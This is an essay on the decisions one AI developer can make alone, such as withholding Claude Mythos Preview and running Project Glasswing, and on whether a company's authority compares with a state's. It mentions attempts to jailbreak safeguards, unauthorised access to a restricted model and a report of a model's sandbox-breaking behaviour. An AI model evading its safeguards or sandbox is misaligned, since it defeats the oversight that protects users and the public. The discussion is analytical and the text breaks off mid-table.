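# How governments, companies and users respond when one AI developer decides alone

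## What one AI developer can decide alone

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Leading examples are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy, change or switch off the model. Because the developer holds them at first, it can make many decisions about release, access, use and safety unilaterally, meaning without another party's consent.

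The decisions an AI developer makes alone affect many people outside the company. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, and the developer's choice of customers determines who gets that help first. Governments, rival companies, customers and ordinary users all have a stake in such choices. Some accept them, some look for a way around them, and a government may use the law to reverse them.

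### The decisions and the means

The most familiar of these decisions is whether and how to release a model. A developer can offer hosted access, where customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, or it can release open weights, which anyone may download. It can also limit release to users it chooses, or not release the model at all. Complete refusal is rare. According to the commentator thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, OpenAI was the only developer before 2026 to initially withhold a finished model from the public entirely, which it did with GPT-2 in 2019.

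Use restrictions govern what customers may do with a model. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. A developer can also withdraw a model from some or all customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it told subscribers that it intended to remove the model from their plans after two weeks unless it had spare computing capacity. Safety pledges cover the developer's own future conduct, such as a promise not to train more dangerous models until certain protections are in place.

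A developer's other means of enforcing these decisions depend on its control of the model's weights. As long as the model runs only on servers the developer trusts, the developer can monitor, filter and charge for every request, and can cut off access. Contracts set terms for customers, and technical safeguards enforce some of the limits on use. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for all types of request, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

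A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of this control. The Chinese company DeepSeek published weights in January 2025, and as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out, nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

### Self-enforcing decisions and decisions that need cooperation

A developer can carry out some decisions alone because it controls the model. For example, a company that keeps a model on its own servers can withhold it from outsiders even if they dispute its right to do so. Other decisions, most clearly a call for the whole industry to slow down, achieve their aim only if other people act on them. Several depend partly on the developer's control and partly on what others do.

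| Decision | Means | What others must do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Hosted access or open weights | Nothing |
| Restricted release | Hosted access, vetting, contracts | Approved users must not share their access |
| Refusal to release | Control of the weights | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights |
| Use restriction | Safeguards, contracts | Users must respect the rules that safeguards cannot check |
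| Withdrawal | Control of hosted access | Nothing, but it is impossible with open weights |
| Safety pledge | The developer's own policy | Nothing for its own conduct; rivals must act too if risk across the industry is to fall |

The distinction between decisions a developer can enforce itself and decisions that need others' cooperation helps to predict how people will respond. If a developer refuses to release a model, people who object can't defeat the refusal by ignoring it. They have to do something difficult: negotiate for access, build or buy a comparable model, steal the weights, or persuade a government to step in. A decision that needs cooperation is much easier to defeat, because a customer can disregard an unmonitored contract clause, or a rival can keep training after a call to slow down, just by carrying on as before. Self-enforcing decisions will therefore probably lead to open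 conflict, and the others to quiet non-compliance. A developer's reputation will probably matter most where it can't enforce its decisions by technical means.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to put stricter protections in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause if it could not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the version of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause and divided the rest into protections Anthropic promised to maintain whatever its competitors did and recommendations for the whole industry. The first group includes the protections it already had against chemical and biological weapons, and the second includes security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states.

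Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, so a company that stops alone falls behind and leaves less careful developers in the lead. Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for any single company to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

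Anthropic could always pause by itself, and in an April clarification it confirmed that it remained free to do so whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026). But a pause by Anthropic alone could not lower the risk from other developers' models, so a pledge that a company seems able to keep by itself can still depend on cooperation to achieve its purpose.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but gave selected organisations access to it. Anthropic's technical report on the model, the *System Card* (2026), describes the sequence of events. Early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely from 24 February. Working without human guidance in tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities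 (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

Anthropic's stated reason was largely this skill at hacking. The examples in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop the attackers. It also believed that other developers would soon have similar models. In June it estimated the gap at 6 to 12 months, and it wanted defenders to use that time to repair their software.

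Some security experts doubted parts of this account. The Next Web quoted Bruce Schneier calling the launch "very much a PR play", although he also thought people were right to be alarmed by its implications. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Detecting a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than finding thousands and writing working attacks, and later figures support Anthropic's description of the model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Still, Fort's result suggests that other people could make some of these discoveries without the model Anthropic withheld.

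Anthropic gave out access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Google is a direct competitor of Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in usage credits and donated 4 million dollars to groups that work on open-source security. The contracts limited partners to cybersecurity work. Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they could work with it without downloading it.

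The Next Web reported that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic then expanded access in steps. Roughly 50 organisations had access in April. Late that month an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed a plan to raise the number to 120, citing the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power that might affect the government's own access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, nevertheless announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, after what the company described as weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing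 into a programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply, as it explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members moved to the least restricted tier, and CNA reported that Anthropic and the US government together vet each organisation in that tier.

Very few people had formal power to review the original choice. Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the policy's checks did not govern that decision. Those checks were also mostly internal. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a post within the company, had the final say on what the model's abilities meant for Anthropic's assessment of risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, had to give approval only in special cases, such as when the company justified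 going ahead partly by how little its model added to existing risk. On 29 April, three weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Trust gained the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Outside testers, including government organisations, had examined the model before the announcement and advised on its risks, but they had no veto.

Public law added few constraints. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to disclose information but do not let regulators halt a release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce the most serious risks, but it does not specify how much reduction is enough, and regulators could not enforce those duties until August 2026. Just Security concluded that no regulator could have demanded Anthropic's restraint and that no government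 could have stopped the company had it chosen otherwise. The second claim was too strong, because US export controls led Anthropic to take two later models offline in June, as Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported.

Those later models, Fable and Mythos, are released in pairs that share one underlying model. The most recent pair, version 5.2, came out in November. Anyone can buy Fable, which routes many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

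### Who responds, and how

Five kinds of actor respond to decisions like these. The home government has jurisdiction over the developer, and for most of the leading companies this is the US government. Foreign governments may want or fear the model but have less power over the company. Rival developers compete for the same customers and often face the same choice a few months later. Customers are the organisations that pay for access, and users are the people who work with the model, either for themselves or as a customer's employees.

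The simplest response is to comply, as a Glasswing partner does when it uses the model only for security work. An actor that wants different terms can bargain. For example, a foreign government outside the first group of partners might offer to help with testing in return for access. A rival can copy the decision. OpenAI also came to reserve unrestricted use of its cyber models for vetted researchers, companies and government partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Others evade the decision by breaking its restrictions without openly contesting them, as the forum members who got into Mythos Preview did and as anyone who uses a jailbreak does.

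Leaving means ceasing to deal with the developer. Substitution means turning to another supplier, or building one's own model, so that the developer's decision no longer matters. A customer can do either without the other. For example, it can keep Claude for programming and use another supplier for security work. OpenAI provided an alternative for security work on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is less capable than Mythos at finding flaws but open to thousands of vetted defenders. Override means using legal or coercive power to reverse or replace the decision, which only governments can do.

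### Why people comply

Compliance can rest on four different reasons, and they do not last equally well when circumstances change.

The most obvious reason to comply with a developer's terms is fear of sanction. A security firm may keep to its contract because Anthropic could close its account. Another reason is self-interest. A bank that uses Mythos to search its own software for flaws is doing what the terms allow, and it would want to do so even without them.

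Dependence is how much worse off an actor would be if it lost access to a developer's model and had to use the next best option. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required business customers to let it keep records of their traffic for 30 days. A software company might dislike that rule but accept it because its engineers would work more slowly with any other model. The developer can impose such terms without threatening anyone, but its leverage weakens as soon as a rival offers an equally good model.

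The remaining reason people comply is that they feel obliged to. Suppose a researcher finds a way past a model's safeguards and could use it without being caught, but reports it because they think the developer should set the rules for its own model. The researcher is responding to the developer's authority, which is the standing to have others treat its decisions as reasons to act. A company can get people to comply for the other reasons even if they think it has no right to decide anything.

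## How a company's authority differs from a state's

People who accept a developer's authority treat its decision as a reason to act in itself, much as law-abiding citizens treat a statute.

### Authority, power and expertise

Philosophers call this kind of reason content-independent because it comes from who made the decision and would mostly still hold if they had decided differently. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers who accept its authority think they should keep to 55, and they would have thought the same about 50 if the legislature had chosen that instead.

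Power is the ability to make people act by force, by reward or by controlling something they need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates how power differs from authority with a dictator's child who gives orders, knowing that the father's government will punish anyone who disobeys. People have a good reason to obey, but the child has no authority over them. Influence is weaker than power and leaves the decision with the other person. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI's decision to reserve its least restricted cyber models for vetted users, but OpenAI had no duty to obey Anthropic.

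Expertise is easy to mistake for authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives you a reason to believe you are ill, but it does not oblige you to accept treatment. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers know more than almost anyone about what Claude can do, which is a reason to believe their warnings. Showing that anyone should obey their rules requires a further argument, and much of the dispute over who should decide is about whether that argument works.

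People can also be wrong about who has authority. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that someone has the right to decide, while normative legitimacy is actually having that right. The sociologist Max Weber studied perceived legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought people accept rulers because they respect tradition, have faith in a particular leader (which he called charisma) or trust legal rules. He also thought that such acceptance holds a social order together more reliably than self-interest or habit.

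AI developers have little tradition to draw on. Anthropic, for example, dates only from 2021. Their published policies and formal reviews resemble Weber's legal authority, but part of their claim to authority rests on particular people. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public described its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That is close to an appeal to charisma, and Weber would have expected difficulty when the founders leave, because faith in particular people does not pass automatically to their successors.

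Weber also distinguished authority from the power a dominant business has over people who need it. In one of his examples, a large bank can dictate terms to borrowers because they need credit, not because they think they owe it obedience. Those who depend on a frontier model accept its developer's terms for much the same reason.

### Raz's test and a developer's safety judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential modern account of when authority is justified. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked whether "subjecting one's will to that of another" can be justified. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that one party has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons they already have by following the first's directives than by relying on their own judgement. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) identifies two further conditions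 that Raz clearly held, and a third on which his writings conflict.

If a hospital's security team asks Claude Fable for working attack code, a filter passes the request to a weaker model. Should the team treat Anthropic's rule as binding even if it finds a way round the filter?

On the normal justification thesis, the team probably should follow the rule. It wants to protect patients and doesn't want to help criminals, but it can't easily tell whether the technique it has found would also help attackers elsewhere, whereas Anthropic has test results and sees patterns across many customers. A national cybersecurity agency with its own testers might judge as well as Anthropic or better, in which case the rule would have no authority over it. Raz accepted that authority is piecemeal in this way, and he doubted that even states have all the authority they claim.

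The dependence condition requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A filter that Anthropic built to stop attackers meets this condition. A restriction it imposed to save computing capacity or attract publicity would not, though customers might still have to accept it as a commercial term. Companies often have several motives, and outsiders can rarely tell which one was decisive.

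Under the independence condition, a company has authority over a matter only if acting well on it is more important than deciding for oneself. A hospital has no strong interest in deciding for itself how to handle attack code. But a country's citizens do have an interest in deciding what their police may do with AI, even if a company in San Francisco would choose more wisely. A developer's judgement can therefore have authority on a technical danger but not on a public policy that involves the same model.

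The disputed condition is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority meets the other conditions. Raz wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but Kirby finds other passages where Raz does without this requirement. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises Raz's theory for including it. This condition is the hardest for AI developers to meet because much of the evidence of danger stays inside the company. Sometimes there is good reason for this, since publishing an attack can help attackers. Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Independent testers can provide some of the missing information if the public has reason to trust them.

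Raz thought that when the conditions hold, a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than just adding to them. The hospital team would then stop reconsidering the question every time the filter blocked a request.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that this makes authority too easy to acquire. A client might do much better by following a financial adviser's every instruction, yet the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. One reply is that people are free not to pursue money, so the adviser is only telling them how to get it if they want it. Safety isn't optional in that way, because nobody is free to disregard whether they are helping an attacker shut down a hospital. But this reply doesn't answer Darwall's point about standing. If the security team gets round the filter and someone is hurt, the team has plainly wronged the victim, but it is less clear that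 it has wronged Anthropic, except by breaking a contract.

Hershovitz (2003) raises a different criticism in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, arguing that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. The test measures how well people do by following an authority. Many democratic theorists think citizens should also respect a vote because it treated them as equals, even if an expert would have chosen better. If they are right, a developer could pass Raz's test and still lack a source of legitimacy that an elected legislature has.

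### Six differences

| | Frontier developer | Democratic state |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right to decide | Ownership of the model, and contracts | A constitution, elections and statutes |
| Enforcement | Filters, closing accounts, suing for breach of contract | Fines, seizure, prison |
| Reach | Its own models, in every country where it offers them | Everyone in its territory, and some foreign trade |
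| Leaving | Change supplier or do without | Emigrate |
| Reasons and appeals | Mostly what it chooses to promise | Duties under public law, which courts can enforce |
| Answers to | Its directors and those who elect them | Voters, the legislature and the courts |

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) traces a state's standing to democratic legitimacy, territory and coercion, and a developer's standing to technical capacity and capital. In law, however, a developer's right to set terms comes from property and contract, and the state makes the rules for both. A legislature can narrow that right, but the developer has no corresponding power over the legislature.

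A state can impose much harsher penalties than an AI developer, but it mostly applies them after someone has broken a rule, whereas a developer can prevent the breach. A driver can ignore a speed limit, but a user can't make a hosted model answer a request that its filter has blocked unless they find a jailbreak. A developer may therefore enforce its rules within its own product more completely than most governments enforce theirs, though it can do very little once a customer leaves.

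A developer's decisions also cross borders more easily than a state's. A change to Claude's terms can take effect in dozens of countries on the same day, while most laws apply only within the borders of the state that passed them. The main exceptions are trade controls, such as the US export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) describes the result as a division between kinds of power. States can regulate markets and restrict the supply of advanced chips, but a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

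How hard it is to leave matters because people often treat staying as consent. The philosopher David Hume rejected this argument for states. He compared a citizen who stays in their birth country to a man who was carried aboard a ship and could escape the captain only by jumping into the sea. A customer that can switch to another model next week is in a much better position to consent than that man, but one that has built its operations around a single model is closer to his situation.

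When a government decides against someone, they can usually demand a legal basis and go to court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A security firm that Anthropic turns away from its least restricted tier has no comparable right, unless Anthropic broke a contract or a specific law. International commitments are also stronger for states than for companies. Chesterman points out that United Nations members promised in 2024 to bring their digital laws into line with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. Governments are not always so accountable, however. Chesterman notes that the US government's testing of frontier models before release was voluntary and that it classified the benchmarking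 process, so outsiders can examine few of its reasons.

### Whom Anthropic answers to

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing in November, shows in unusual detail who controls a frontier developer. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of shares set out in the filing. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class E shares give employees other than the founders a vote on limited matters, and Class N shares, meant mainly for business partners, generally carry no vote. Holders of the two remaining classes control the company.

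Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing provides for five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and would have to act through the directors it elects.

The seven co-founders control the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. They control it through a company called Founder LLC, in which each founder has one vote, so any four can decide how the LLC votes. They also own ordinary shares, which after the offering give each founder another 1.6% of the total vote, according to a second report by Financial Express. If all seven voted together, they would have about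 61%.

Technology founders often keep more votes than their investment would give them. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has about 42% of the rights to SpaceX's cash flow but more than 80% of the votes. Anthropic's founders each own a smaller part of their company, about 3.2% of the Class A stock, and their special vote does not depend on keeping that stock. Anthropic differs from other companies in combining this vote with a trust that has no financial stake and chooses most of the board. The company said the arrangement had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

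Under the filing, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. The filing also has provisions for the loss of the trust's share. Even then, directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

That purpose has some legal weight. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated mission. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. The directors must consider the interests of a foreign hospital whose systems depend on a decision about Mythos, but the hospital has no vote and can't sue over how they weighed those interests.

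Formal independence can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's directors had no duty to maximise profit when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. According to Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, only three companies have ever let guardians of a mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two arrangements ran into serious trouble. Anthropic's share structure would defeat a hostile shareholder vote, but it would not stop employees from threatening to resign, which helped defeat OpenAI's board.

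### Theories of private authority

Political scientists studied businesses that make rules for others well before AI developers began doing so. In *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999), Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter examined industry associations, cartels, rating agencies and similar arrangements. They argued that private actors have authority when the people subject to their rules accept the rules as legitimate and mostly follow them, and when governments have explicitly or implicitly let them decide. On this view, a developer's authority should shrink quickly once a government decides that the matter is its own responsibility. The export controls of June 2026 fit that prediction. Most of these arrangements involve cooperation between firms, which also suggests that a rule shared by several developers will have more authority than one developer's policy.

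Benjamin Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) examined rules that spread through markets without any government requiring them, mainly in forest certification. The Forest Stewardship Council set standards for timber, independent auditors checked producers, and large retailers asked for certified wood. The Council's authority came from these outside audiences, who could withdraw it. If AI follows the same pattern, safety rules will gain authority when big customers or insurers insist on them and someone other than the developer checks compliance. Competing sets of rules will also appear, as they did when the American forest industry responded to the Council with its own certification scheme. Anthropic's access programme falls short of Cashore's model in one important way, because the company writes the rules, applies them and profits from the product.

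Jessica Green, in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), distinguished authority that states delegate from authority that private actors create for themselves and persuade others to accept. She expected delegation where powerful states agree and have a strong institution to oversee the work, and self-created authority where they disagree. Governments are far from agreement on frontier AI, so her theory predicts that developers will keep writing most of the international rules. Within one country, a government can become involved sooner. Anthropic set the restrictions on Mythos Preview by itself in April, but by October it was vetting members of the least restricted tier together with the US government. The company therefore no longer relies only on its own standing, though this is still not delegation in Green's sense, because Anthropic designed the programme.

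These theories explain when people accept private rules. They do not settle whether people should.

### The supplier's case

The best argument for letting developers decide needs no claim that they are wise or represent anyone:

1. A developer owns its model and may, within the law, choose whether to sell access and on what terms.
2. A customer who accepts those terms agrees to follow them.
3. The agreement is valid if the customer knew the terms and could have refused at a tolerable cost.
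4. Customers can refuse, because other developers sell comparable models.
5. A developer may therefore set conditions on the use of its model, and customers who accept them should keep to them.

People already accept this reasoning elsewhere. A chemical company may refuse to supply a buyer who won't say what the chemicals are for, and the buyer can look for another supplier. The argument also appeals politically because, when several developers set different terms, one body's mistake doesn't bind everyone, and a government that wants help with something dangerous has to find a developer willing to sell it.

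Premise 4 is the weakest. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes how the US military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran after a government-wide ban, because the model was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. If the Pentagon could not leave promptly, a regional hospital probably can't either. A defender can reply that people often make binding agreements under pressure. Someone who buys health insurance for fear of ruin still owes the premiums, and a soldier who promises to lay down arms in return for his life is still bound by the promise. This reply shows that a dependent customer may have to keep its word, but not that the terms were fair. Railways and telephone companies were legally required to serve everyone on reasonable terms partly because customers had nowhere else to go, and there would be a similar case for imposing that duty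 on a developer without close rivals.

Another objection is that the agreement covers only the people who made it. If Anthropic gives a powerful bug-finding model to one software company and refuses another, the second company's users bear some of the risk, although nobody asked them. Anthropic can fairly answer that all businesses affect outsiders and that general laws exist to protect them, but then a legislature has to decide what outsiders are owed.

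The argument supports refusals to sell and restrictions on customers, but it gives a rival no reason to join a slowdown, since the rival hasn't agreed to anything.

### The case for public decision

The opposing argument starts with the people whom a contract leaves out:

1. The use of a strategic technology affects the safety and freedom of everyone in a country, including people who never deal with its developer.
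2. They disagree about how to use it, yet some decisions must apply to them all.
3. When people have to live under one decision despite disagreeing, a fair procedure gives each of them an equal say.
4. An accountable government has such a procedure, and a company does not.
5. Only an accountable government may therefore decide how people use the technology.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Democratic theorists such as Thomas Christiano and Jeremy Waldron argue that someone who defies a fair vote because they are sure they know better is treating their own judgement as worth more than everyone else's, even if they mean well. Abiri applies this reasoning to the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to shape Claude's values. He credits the company with serious work and openness, but argues that publishing a rule does not make its writers accountable to the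 people it affects. In his view, legislatures and treaties should decide whether AI identifies bombing targets, and the decision should not depend on one chief executive's moral strength.

Abiri also uses Anthropic's own research to counter the claim that public participation is impractical. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, and a model trained on them showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, with equivalent performance. The experiment shows that participation is feasible, but not who has the right to decide, because a sample of Americans has no more authority than Anthropic to set rules for users in dozens of other countries.

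Developers often say that they understand their models best. Wang argues that this doesn't by itself entitle them to the final say over how a model is used. Suppose an AI agent proposes to change a bank's payment system. The developer may know how often the model makes mistakes, but the bank knows which services depend on the system, who may approve the change and whether it can be reversed. The bank will also have to explain any failure to its customers and regulators. Wang concludes that organisations using AI should have the final say on such actions, while developers keep strong authority over the release of dangerous capabilities. He has developed a system for recording these approvals and acknowledges that this may bias him towards his conclusion.

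Wang's reasoning supports a stronger conclusion than he draws. If the people who bear the consequences should decide, the public has the strongest claim over a release that could endanger it. Knowing about the danger first gives the developer a duty to warn and perhaps a right to stop the release in an emergency, but by Wang's own distinction it does not give the developer the final decision.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block or reverse releases. He would limit that power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and add protections against political favouritism. But he also fears what governments could do with AI, and writes that it may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either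 governments or companies.

Even if only a government may make rules for everyone, it does not follow that the government may force a particular company to help it. A citizen can accept a parliament's right to declare war and still decline to design weapons. People who think governments should decide can reply that states do compel businesses in emergencies, and that a strategic technology may be worth little to the public if its makers can refuse to supply it. But they would need evidence of a real emergency, and their case is weaker when the company refuses only one use and another supplier exists.

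Premise 4 has a related difficulty, because the democratic argument is strongest for laws that an elected legislature has passed. An official who demands new contract terms has that authority only as far as a statute allows, and courts can find that the official exceeded it. On most versions of the theory, a majority also has no authority to deny some citizens their basic equality, which is why mass surveillance is such a hard case.

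The argument is also weaker for people outside the United States, for whom a decision by Washington may be no more accountable than one by Anthropic. Kenyans and Belgians are affected by the decisions of the government that controls Anthropic's exports but, unlike Americans, cannot vote it out. International agreement could in principle provide the missing accountability, but Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

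These arguments conflict less often than their supporters' disputes suggest. The supplier's case is strong where no law applies, where the buyer has alternatives and where the company is only refusing to take part. The public case is strong where a rule must apply to everyone, including rival developers. They conflict when a government orders a company to supply something it would rather withhold, or when a company becomes so hard to replace that its terms function as public policy.

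### The same rule from two sources

Suppose Anthropic announces that only organisations maintaining critical software may use a certain model, and only to find and repair flaws. Now suppose a US regulator instead issues the same rule for all models of that capability.

A bank's security team that wants to follow good guidance has almost the same reason to comply whether the rule comes from a regulator or from Anthropic, because the danger and the advice are the same. Under Raz's test, the main difference is coordination. The regulator's rule also binds Anthropic's rivals, so the team's restraint is less likely to be pointless. If Anthropic were the only company with such a model, that difference would mostly disappear.

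Who made the rule matters much more to people who never signed a contract. A rival developer can ignore Anthropic's rule and sell a similar model to anyone, but it would break the law if it ignored the regulator's. Anthropic can rewrite its own rule next month if a large customer complains, whereas the regulator's rule binds it until the regulator changes that rule through the proper procedure. A small software company that the rule excludes could challenge the regulator in court and demand its reasons, but it could only send a complaint to Anthropic, which might not answer.

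Anthropic can justify a rule as a supplier's terms only for customers who had a real choice. A regulator can justify the same rule as public law only if it acted within powers that a legislature gave it. If an official instead phoned Anthropic and threatened to cancel its government contracts unless it adopted the rule, the wording would be identical, but the rule would have neither the customers' free agreement nor the backing of a public law. In all three cases, a company in Nairobi that needs the model could not vote for anyone who made the rule.

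## Perceived legitimacy and whether it changes behaviour

A bank's security team may have almost the same reason to follow a rule from Anthropic as to follow an identical rule from a regulator. But its beliefs about Anthropic and the regulator partly determine whether it treats the two rules alike.

Those beliefs make up the rule-makers' perceived legitimacy, as distinct from their normative legitimacy, which is their actual right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that people who argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually arguing about its right to decide, not about what anyone believes. An opinion poll can't settle that argument, but it can help predict what people will do, because they act on their beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong. Drivers stop for a convincing impostor in a police uniform,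 and voters may reject an honest election they think was rigged.

### What people judge

Much research on organisations starts from the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition of legitimacy, which Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* also quotes. Under this definition, people see an organisation as legitimate when they generally assume that its actions are proper by their society's standards. Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy.

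Reinecke and Bommel describe pragmatic legitimacy as the verdict of self-interested people looking for a favourable exchange. A security company that received Mythos Preview before its competitors might approve of Project Glasswing for this reason. Moral legitimacy is the judgement that an organisation is doing the right thing, whether or not the person judging benefits. A hospital that Anthropic left out could still think that the maintainers of widely used software should go first. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people take an organisation's role for granted. Few people ask why a software company may set the price of its own product, but deciding which banks can repair their systems first is not a familiar role for a company.

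These kinds of support should last for different lengths of time. A partner that approves only because it benefits will probably lose interest when a rival offers better terms. Moral approval can survive a rival's better offer, but it may not survive evidence that the developer acted for publicity.

Political scientists who study the European Union, notably Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, divide the grounds for legitimacy differently: people can accept a decision because those affected took part in making it, because the procedure was fair and open, or because the results were good. The legitimacy of Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview rests mostly on results, since the company's procedure was largely internal and the organisations it left out took no part in the decision.

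Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good performance does not give anyone the right to decide. Social media companies gave far more people a chance to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should control what everyone sees. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of its decisions to remove posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can make a company's use of power less arbitrary but can't justify the company having that power.

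Companies have also tried public participation. Meta has held citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI has funded research on democratic ways to govern AI. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that such exercises usually leave the company in control of who takes part, what they discuss and whether it accepts their advice. Cohen and Suzor want people outside the company to be able to challenge its decisions. They say this requires ways for the people affected to organise, independent information, and a division of power within the company's governance.

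### A standard for institutions without voters

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the United Nations Security Council, which make rules for people who don't vote in the same elections. They argued that agreement between states is not enough to make such bodies legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They also rejected global democracy as a requirement, since nothing like it exists. Their own standard combines several tests, which also suit an AI developer whose decisions affect dozens of countries.

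| Test | What it requires | Project Glasswing in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
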